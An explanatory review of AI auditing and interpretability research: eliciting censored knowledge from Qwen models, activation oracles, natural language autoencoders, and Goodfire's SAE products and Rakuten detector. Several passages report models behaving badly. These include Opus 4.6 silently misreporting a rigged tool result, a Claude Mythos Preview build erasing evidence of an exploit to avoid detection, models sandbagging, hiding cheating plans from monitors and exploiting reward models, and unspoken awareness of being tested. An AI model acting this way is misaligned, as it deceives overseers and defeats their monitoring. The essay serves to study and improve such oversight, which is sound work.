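### Are planted secrets too easy to find?

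The main objection to these experiments is that a secret planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. AuditBench cites work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, and the first draft of the secret-elicitation study got a misleading result for this reason. Anthropic's three successful teams found a small set of documents that explained everything, but Anthropic warns that auditors can't count on this. A secret that develops gradually over several stages of training may also be spread more widely through the model.

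Planted secrets could be harder to find in some respects than secrets a model develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models learned directly when and how to underperform. A model that had to work this out for itself might do so in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. It might also represent its own deception more clearly, which would make the deception easier for probes to detect.

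Researchers have tried to meet the objection by adding unrelated training data and by planting each behaviour in several ways, as in AuditBench. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead uses secrets that no researcher planted. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models usually give false answers on these subjects but occasionally give true ones, which shows that they have some of the knowledge. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on these subjects and counted how many of about 1,500 facts the answers contained.

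The most reliable methods were having the model continue plain text outside the chat format, showing it truthful answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. On the smaller model, fine-tuning raised the share of facts that appeared across ten answers from 26 to 73 per cent. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

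Some of these methods may work by weakening the censorship instead of encouraging honesty. Filling the prompt with unrelated chat also made answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset.

White-box methods had mixed results. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on simple statements made under instructions to be truthful or untruthful, and the probes could also recognise false answers on censored subjects. But a censored model was generally better at this than the probes when the researchers presented the answer as another model's. On the larger model, this worked almost as well as using an uncensored judge. A few of the features an SAE surfaced seemed to add information, but most were tied to words already in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that SAEs were effective here.

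Having the model write in the user's role had been the best way to expose all three planted secrets on direct questions, but with the censored models it made answers less truthful than simply asking. One censored model tended to stop early, and the other went on to write a reply in the assistant's role, which was still censored.

Testing censored models only partly answers the objection. Developers still trained the censorship into them on purpose, and it is easier to get the truth from models that sometimes tell it than from models that never do. The study also skipped the first step of an audit, which is working out what to ask about. The researchers already knew which subjects were censored and what the true answers were, whereas Anthropic's four teams had to discover that they should ask about reward models.

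## Can a language model put another model's activations into words?

SAEs and the logit lens leave an auditor with a list of features or tokens to interpret. Another approach is to give the activation to a second language model and train it to describe the activation in prose. Researchers then don't need to train a dictionary or label features. A sentence can also express more than a list, for example that the user writes in English but is probably Russian. But a fluent model can fill gaps in its description with plausible guesses.

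### Early methods and their main weakness

The first methods needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, copy an activation from the target model (the one under study) into a prompt that a second model is processing. If the prompt is "The name of the city is", the second model's continuation is treated as a description of the activation. Pan and colleagues then created LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations. They recorded the activations in conversations where the target was following a known instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, so they knew the right answers and could fine-tune a second model to give them.

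A second model that correctly answers questions about a target model's activations may be using its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions about familiar facts, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained on LatentQA answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly when given the target's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama given only the original text got the same score.

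Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about invented people, with invented foods, sports and countries. The second model, which had not learned these facts, got none of them right from the target's activations. When only the second model knew the facts, it produced them in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the type of fact, and those answers can't have come from the target.

### Activation oracles

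In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which train on a wider range of tasks. An oracle learns from LatentQA's questions, from yes-or-no questions based on seven classification tasks, and from predicting the text just before or after an activation. The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much training data for it as they like.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. If $r$ is the oracle's own residual stream at the placeholder after an early layer, and $h$ is the target's activation, the oracle continues from

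$$r + \lVert r \rVert \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

as Denamganaï (2026) explains in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The scaling gives the inserted activation the same length as $r$, so neither swamps the other.

The developers tested their oracles on four auditing tasks. Three used the secrets from Cywiński and colleagues' second study: a word, a hidden instruction and the user's gender. In the fourth, the oracle had to identify how fine-tuning had changed an emergently misaligned model. To find the secret word, the developers gave the oracle activations from the token that opens the assistant's turn and asked, "What is the secret word?" The oracles beat every earlier method on the word and on gender, and matched a specialised method on the misaligned model. Black-box methods were still better at finding the hidden instruction. The oracles had trained only on activations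 from the original models, but they could evidently interpret those from fine-tuned versions too.

Activation oracles have done worse on some simpler questions. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle read a model's activations on the tokens just before it answered A or B, and predicted the answer with an AUC of only 0.55. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, the oracle made up numbers regardless of the problem. On subjects that Chinese models lie about, an oracle answered more readily when it was given no activations. The fine-tuning may therefore have weakened the model's censorship, and if so, the oracle's true answers don't show that it was reading activations.

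A question can also suggest its own answer. If an auditor asks whether the target model represents the user as Russian, an oracle can output "yes" just because the idea is plausible. And the auditor has to think of the question first, which was the hard part of the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation without being given a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) builds each NLA from two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a token in a fixed prompt and describes it in four or five short passages. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that the activation came from, predicts the activation from the description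 alone. Like an SAE, an NLA passes the activation through a restricted code, but its code is a few hundred tokens of English.

If $z$ is a description that the verbaliser (AV) writes for activation $h$, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

The researchers scale both vectors to length 1, so this error depends only on the vectors' directions. It equals $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

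The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves its choice of words the same, so the reconstruction error provides no useful gradient. For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction errors more likely.

As an unmodified copy of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received a mid-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. After this training, the pair explained 30% to 40% of the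 variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80% for three Claude models.

The loss does not require readable English. In some early runs without the supervised start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style also helps keep the descriptions readable.

Even a readable description could contain a hidden code, for instance in the order of its points. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the gap did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions caused a much larger drop, but a summary leaves out information. Denamganaï looked for private codes in two open NLAs by giving each one's descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with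 its verbaliser. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B showed no sign of a code, but the one for Gemma 3 12B used some private conventions.

Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. It also pairs a verbaliser with a reconstructor, starts with supervised training, and then uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made different implementation choices, applied the method to much larger models and tested it in audits.

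NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE needs only a few matrix operations for each activation.

### Russian replies and a rigged tool

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the reply was in Russian and the only obvious clue in the prompt was the word "vodka". The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, and almost never mentioned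 other foreign languages.

Because the model seemed to be searching for the user's "real" language, the researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They found such examples in the training data, which is strong confirmation because this evidence doesn't depend on the NLA.

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where it misreported the tool's result, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

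They checked the NLA's account of where the answer came from using attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. The SAE features supported the account. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's result.

An auditor might have thought of both causes without an NLA. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviours, but not their causes, to two older Claude models and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses about each behaviour. Both models put the right cause of the tool error first every time. For the language switching, the right cause was among the first three guesses in all ten samples from one model and six of the ten from the other. The NLA could still have helped the auditors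 choose between hypotheses, which Karvonen and colleagues regard as an important skill for these tools to improve.

Researchers can also edit a description and test whether the edit changes the model's behaviour. They pass the original and the edited version through the reconstructor and steer with the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

For the couplet about the hungry rabbit, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". Steering then changed the rhyme about half the time. But the description now contained "mouse", so the steering may simply have promoted that word.

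A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference, Opus gave more odd numbers than when they steered with a random direction. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reply in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the model may have responded to the edit as it would to a new instruction. The experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that it is a belief. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

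### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Models can behave better when they recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but they don't always say they have recognised it. To look for unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A grading model read the descriptions, and the transcript counted as showing awareness if any of them referred to a test.

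Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare these results with. Instead, they made three changes that should strengthen or weaken such a belief.

They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The NLA detected awareness of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but both were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports rates of 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on them.

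Next, they steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite prompts to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. On all 11 evaluations, measured awareness stayed the same or fell, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

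The percentages are useful only for comparisons. If each description has a chance $p$ of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript by mistake is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

This is about 5 per cent when $p$ is 1 in 1,000 and 39 per cent when it is 1 in 100. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether it would blackmail an engineer, Opus openly mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected that awareness, because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage.

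Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that it could reflect a benchmark's formatting or a prompt's artificial wording. Such a signal would respond to the same three changes. One control partly answers this objection. The NLA rarely detected awareness in real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or jailbreaks, even though these can look like safety tests. Real exam questions from students would be a better control for formatting.

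Anthropic has also used NLAs in audits where nobody can check the answer directly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of an exploit it had devised. The NLA's output described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to agents investigating the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits reward-model errors. Earlier successes had depended on access to the training data, but agents with only an NLA and ordinary chat could find the root cause. In a typical successful run, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the model had added chocolate, and found NLA descriptions identifying this as a known reward-model bias.

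The researchers trained both the NLA and an SAE on general text, without the documents about reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general, and it did not reliably improve the agents' success. The NLA also helped agents that had all of the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because they found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found.

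The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. The researchers picked one where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on later layers produced text that mentioned particular habits but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained what that model had learned about reward models. It might have decoded only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and added the connection to reward-model bias itself. This would hardly matter to an auditor looking for the root cause, but it would undermine the stronger claim that the model was representing reward-model bias while it wrote the recipe.

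### What the descriptions get wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. The easiest to catch are about the text the target model was reading. For the rabbit prompt, descriptions quoted an introduction, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract each description's claims about the text and check them against it. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, and claims about fine details, such as quotations, were right least often. For example, a description might have the right dynasty but include a king whom the text never mentions. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject.

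The training objective may explain these errors. A description only has to lead the reconstructor to roughly the right activation, and the wrong king from the right dynasty may be close enough. The researchers found some support for this when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by related false claims and then unrelated false ones. The pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

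Repetition is a more practical guide to accuracy, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and put little weight on isolated details. Repetition is not independent confirmation, however, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and could lead the verbaliser to the same mistake.

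More training doesn't reduce confabulation. In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed single claims in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and found that the reconstruction sometimes depended on a claim's wording even though the claim was false.

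Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee truthful descriptions. Suppose the verbaliser swapped "rewarded" and "penalised" in every description and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions would be the same, but the descriptions would mislead every human reader. A paraphrase test would miss this, because a paraphrase would keep the swapped meanings. The steering experiment with odd and even numbers is better evidence, since changing "rewarded" to "penalised" had the effect expected from the words' ordinary meanings. Denamganaï also cites an NLA that researchers deliberately started on implausible claims. It rebuilt activations nearly as well as a standard NLA, although a judge found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

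Šekrst and Geld make a similar distinction between identifying an activation and explaining it. A description may lead the reconstructor to the right activation without explaining what that activation does, just as a street address identifies a house without describing it.

### From the text to the model's thinking

Even perfect accuracy about the text would not show that an NLA is right about the model's thinking. Suppose a description says that the prompt is an exam question and that the model suspects a test. The verbaliser could read the exam question from the activation and guess the suspicion, because a model might well be suspicious in that situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their study of confabulation covers only claims about the text.

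Researchers can check a few claims about a model's processing by running the model again. If a prompt contains a hint, for example, they can remove it and see whether the answer changes. Denamganaï did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, a blog post by jaisood, reports that NLAs can mention an influence without indicating whether it changed the outcome.

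Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several rivals with one or two details changed. If $s$ is the judge's score with the right description and $s_0$ is its score with descriptions shuffled between conversations, the gain is

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

so 0 means the description was no help and 1 means perfect ranking. A judge that read NLA descriptions gained 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma. The same judge gained 92 to 100 per cent when it read the transcript. Identifying which conversation a description came from was much easier, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen across several methods. This fits the pattern in Anthropic's results, where themes were more reliable than details.

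Karvonen and colleagues, who include three of the NLA paper's co-authors, tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the model made the error in one of 30. They collected many such experiments and asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour.

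| What the agent could use | AUC for predicting the effect of an edit |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, the NLA lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions often mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

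Some descriptions were misleading. When a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions at that point were about listing famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, so the agent wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

These results are much worse than those from auditing games with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret stands out because the concept appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which of many concepts mattered. Their test did not allow the tools to intervene on the model, so it provides little evidence about experiments such as steering with edited descriptions.

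### Attempts to improve the method

Bazzani and Mossing found a task on which NLA descriptions do help. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations seem to contain information that Qwen can't report when asked, although the trained verbaliser may have made some of the inferences itself. A more capable model may not need the descriptions, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

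Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA could detect a model making things up. They gave Qwen office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without invented results, only about 1 per cent of descriptions were wrongly flagged. They did not use this test to compare designs because the results varied too much between training runs.

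Their improved NLA reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. In a short final stage of training, a judge model also rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This stage made claims about the text substantially more accurate. When the researchers applied the penalty throughout training, the verbaliser learned to write vaguer descriptions, which are harder to get wrong. The judge ignores claims about the model's inner state because it can't check them, so the improvement may not extend to the claims that auditors care about most.

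An NLA can also describe the average of many activations, so a long transcript needs fewer descriptions. Averaging worked well for detecting invented results, because the signs of invention were spread across the whole passage, but badly for finding secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's turn. Auditors may also be able to reuse an NLA. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA trained on one model works on lightly fine-tuned versions of it with little loss in variance explained.

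Better reconstruction, however, doesn't always make an NLA more useful to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their NLAs over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, and scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100. After that, the reconstructions kept improving and the NLAs got better at revealing secret words, but they got worse at identifying a book's period and at showing how Qwen had solved a maths problem. A developer who uses variance explained to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with a less useful NLA.

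## How did Goodfire turn this research into a business?

Goodfire began in 2024, according to Contrary Research, after other organisations had done most of the research behind its products. Goodfire now says that many of its staff "helped pioneer" work on SAEs, automatic labelling and AlphaZero. This is more accurate than the early company page's claim that they had "introduced" it. In all three cases, someone now at Goodfire co-wrote an early paper while working elsewhere.

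### Who did the original work?

Lee Sharkey's claim to credit for SAEs is based on the 2022 Conjecture report and the 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues, which were among the first attempts to train SAEs on language models. Anthropic produced the most detailed early evidence and the first results on a commercial model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed several of the later designs. Goodfire credited both Anthropic's work and Sharkey's in its first technical report.

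Nick Cammarata was second author on OpenAI's 2023 study of neuron labels, which gives him a strong claim to credit for automatic labelling in language models, though MILAN had already automatically labelled neurons in image models. EleutherAI and Transluce later did much of the work that made labelling affordable.

Tom McGrath, who founded Goodfire with Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, led the 2022 study of how AlphaZero acquired human chess concepts. He also co-authored a later paper, with Lisa Schut as first author, on an experiment with four grandmasters. That experiment was closer to extracting new knowledge from a model.

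### Selling features as controls

Goodfire's first public product, in September 2024, was a chat interface for Meta's Llama 3 8B that let users see SAE features and change their strengths. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how it worked. Goodfire trained the SAE on the residual stream at layer 19, using a million real conversations with chatbots. SAEs trained on web text also found interesting features, but these transferred less well to chat. Web text lacks the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, and the researchers suspected that many features that control a reply's style are active on those tokens.

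Claude wrote the labels from passages that activated each feature at a range of strengths. In the stricter of two tests, a language model read a label and had to pick the matching passage out of four, with the other three taken from features with similar labels. Claude labelled some of the most influential features badly because they were active on punctuation or special tokens. It described the token and missed the information about the conversation that the feature carried there.

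A user who wanted to change a reply also needed to know which features had shaped it. The interface estimated this by asking how much the score of the chosen token would change if a feature's strength changed slightly:

$$A_j = \sum_t \frac{\partial (\pi - \bar\pi)}{\partial f_{j,t}}$$

Here $f_{j,t}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at token $t$, $\pi$ is the score of the token the model chose, and $\bar\pi$ is the average score over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average leaves out features that raise every token's score equally, since these don't affect the model's choice.

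The user could then set a feature anywhere between its highest recorded strength and the negative of that value. Goodfire added only the resulting change to the model's original activation, so whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct was kept. This avoids the damage caused by running a model on an SAE's reconstructions.

Some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked almost the same had no effect. The researchers also found groups of "echo" features that were active on similar text. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage these groups, because it is the same for two features with strengths of 0.5 as for one with a strength of 1. Strengthening one echo was usually enough to bring out a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour often meant turning down several. Suppressing a behaviour is therefore the harder task for a customer.

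In December 2024, Goodfire released Ember, which gave programmers similar controls over Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. A programmer could look up features by their labels, or describe the desired behaviour in a short prompt and let an "Auto Steer" mode choose the features and strengths. Programmers could also set conditions for steering. In one demonstration, Ember strengthened a refusal feature when it detected signs of a jailbreak. Goodfire tested this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of jailbreak attempts, and reported a large gain in robustness. But a test on jailbreak prompts alone can't measure how often such a system would refuse harmless requests.

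Goodfire also used Ember's features to build a small decision tree that classified the sentiment of financial text. The tree used three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was right 75 per cent of the time in Goodfire's own test. The tree's decisions are easy to follow, but its accuracy means little without the score of a simple alternative, such as counting words.

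In January 2025, Goodfire released the SAEs themselves, and Sheshadri and colleagues later used the one for Llama 3.3 70B in their replication of Anthropic's auditing game. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. AxBench had already found that prompting steered models much better than SAE features did, though Goodfire hasn't linked the decision to that result.

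Goodfire's 2026 product, Silico, is for people who build models. PulseAugur's summary of an MIT Technology Review article describes it as a tool for looking inside a model and adjusting it during training.

### Finding personal data at Rakuten

Goodfire's best-documented customer project is a detector that finds personal information in messages sent to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Rakuten wanted to filter out names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before passing messages on. The detector had to work in English and Japanese, run cheaply on every message and miss very little. For privacy reasons, it had to learn from invented messages.

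Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the solution. Llama 3.1 8B runs beside the main model and processes each message in chunks of up to 128 tokens. An SAE with 32,768 features converts each token's activation at layer 12 into feature strengths. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then assigns the token to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none.

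Goodfire and Rakuten compared this detector, an SAE probe, with probes trained directly on Llama's activations. The detector kept its accuracy much better when they moved from invented messages to real ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no such advantage for SAE probes.

The Goodfire team offered several explanations. The difference between invented and real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests. Its SAE was also relatively small, with eight features per activation dimension compared with 32 in most earlier work, so features may have split less. The task was to classify single tokens, not whole texts, and many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. In a separate test on invented data, the ordinary probe did better on English alone, but that test used different SAEs for different languages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of language.

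The most striking result compares two ways of using the same Llama model. When the researchers simply asked Llama to find the personal data, its F1 score was 51 per cent. With the SAE probe, the score was 96 per cent. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall $R$, the share of personal data that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

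A detector with a score of 96 per cent could miss 4 items in 100, or 7 if 99 per cent of its flags are correct. For a company that mainly fears missed items, recall is the more important figure.

The gap between 51 and 96 per cent also overstates the value of looking inside the model, because the probe had learned from labelled examples of the task and the prompted Llama had not. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same task. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe's recall when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and had higher recall when covering half of them was enough.

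Goodfire published this result and concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings. It argues that SAE probes let a company add detectors for other kinds of data at almost no extra running cost, without retraining a model or disturbing its existing detectors. Ordinary probes have the same advantage. SAE features should also make it easier to check what a detector relies on. The team said its features were very interpretable but did not publish the evidence.

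The cost savings don't depend on the SAE either. The probe was about 10 times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with similar accuracy. Goodfire's customer page gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Most of the saving comes from running a small model that doesn't have to write an answer, so an ordinary probe would save about as much.

Staff from both companies wrote the study, and no outside group has repeated it. Rakuten's decision to use the detector is some evidence that it works well enough in practice. Goodfire doesn't claim that SAEs are best for every detector. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell, list hallucination, harmful intent and personal data as areas where SAE features sometimes do worse than probes on raw activations.

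### Training on what a probe detects

Goodfire's most disputed idea is to use a model's internal signals to train it as well as to monitor it. The company calls the broader programme intentional design. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with Balsam and McGrath, describes the first proof of concept, which aims to reduce hallucinations. Goodfire trained a probe to detect invented claims, then used it to steer the model while it answered and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning.

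Goodfire's paper on the method, *Features as Rewards* (2026), applied it to Gemma 3 12B. When a probe flags a claim as doubtful, the model tries to correct or withdraw it. Other probes score the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Goodfire reported that the trained model was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original. That figure is for the model running together with its probes, so training accounts for only part of the reduction.

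A model trained this way might learn to fool the probe instead of becoming more truthful. OpenAI saw something similar in 2025 when it penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. The model learned to cheat without writing down the plan. In an essay that year, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", because developers who use it may lose their means of catching a deceptive model.

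Balsam and McGrath take the worry seriously and say that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research. Their main safeguard is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. Suppose the model writes a text $y$, and the probe $p$ estimates the chance that it contains an invented claim. The reward could come from the activations of the model in training, $h_\theta$, or from those of the frozen copy, $h_0$:

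$$r_{\text{live}} = -p\big(h_\theta(y)\big), \qquad r_{\text{frozen}} = -p\big(h_0(y)\big)$$

With the live version, the model can earn a higher reward by changing its activations while writing the same false text, but with the frozen version it has to change the text. Goodfire is betting that a model can more easily learn to write fewer false claims than to write false claims that look true when checked with the earlier, frozen version.

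This prevents the most direct form of evasion, but a model could still learn wording that the frozen copy misreads. The probe's detection rate can also fall without any evasion. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 false claims and the probe catches 80. Training removes 75 of those 80 but none of the 20 that the probe misses. The model now makes only 25 false claims, but the probe catches just 5 of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 80 to 20 per cent. A developer who still relied on the original rate would badly underestimate how many false claims remain.

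Developers can't avoid the difficulty by rewarding only what a model writes, since models also learn to exploit judges that assess only their output. For example, researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, and it put chocolate in its recipes to do so. The best argument for using an internal signal is that it might catch false claims that would convince a person. Developers can also check results on hallucinations against facts in the world, but they often can't do this for deception, so a deception probe weakened by training would be much harder to replace. As a precaution, they could keep some monitors out of training and check whether they still work afterwards. Success on hallucinations in a 12-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that the approach would be safe for deception in a far more capable one.

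### DNA models and a blood test for Alzheimer's

Goodfire also uses interpretability to learn about the world from scientific models. Its best-known project of this kind is on Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute that predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts text. Evo 2 learned from genomes without labels for their parts. Goodfire and Arc trained an SAE on its activations and found features that matched the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others that matched structures in the proteins that genes encode.

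Another feature responded to viral DNA that had become part of a bacterium's genome, and to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR immune systems. The researchers checked their features against biologists' existing annotations, which were independent of the model. This comparison shows that Evo 2 had learned real biology, but mostly biology that people already knew.

A follow-up study in August 2025, *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, looked at how the model represents species. Goodfire found that these representations lie along a curved surface in activation space, with closely related species near one another. It again checked its findings against existing knowledge, in this case the evolutionary tree that biologists have worked out from genetic data.

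The Alzheimer's project went further because it produced a new hypothesis. Prima Mente, a company that applies AI to brain disease, had built a model that uses fragments of DNA circulating in a person's blood to predict whether they have Alzheimer's. In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente reported that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which researchers had not previously proposed as a marker of the disease. They then built a much simpler classifier based on fragment length and found that it also worked on a separate group of patients.

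The simple classifier doesn't use the model's activations, so its success can't be an artifact of the interpretability method. But the differences in fragment length could still reflect something other than Alzheimer's, such as age or sample handling, which both affect the DNA in blood. Larger studies would have to rule out such causes before doctors could use the marker. The finding also doesn't explain how Alzheimer's would change the fragments.

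Goodfire announced further scientific partnerships in 2025, on materials with Radical AI in July and on genomic medicine in September.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

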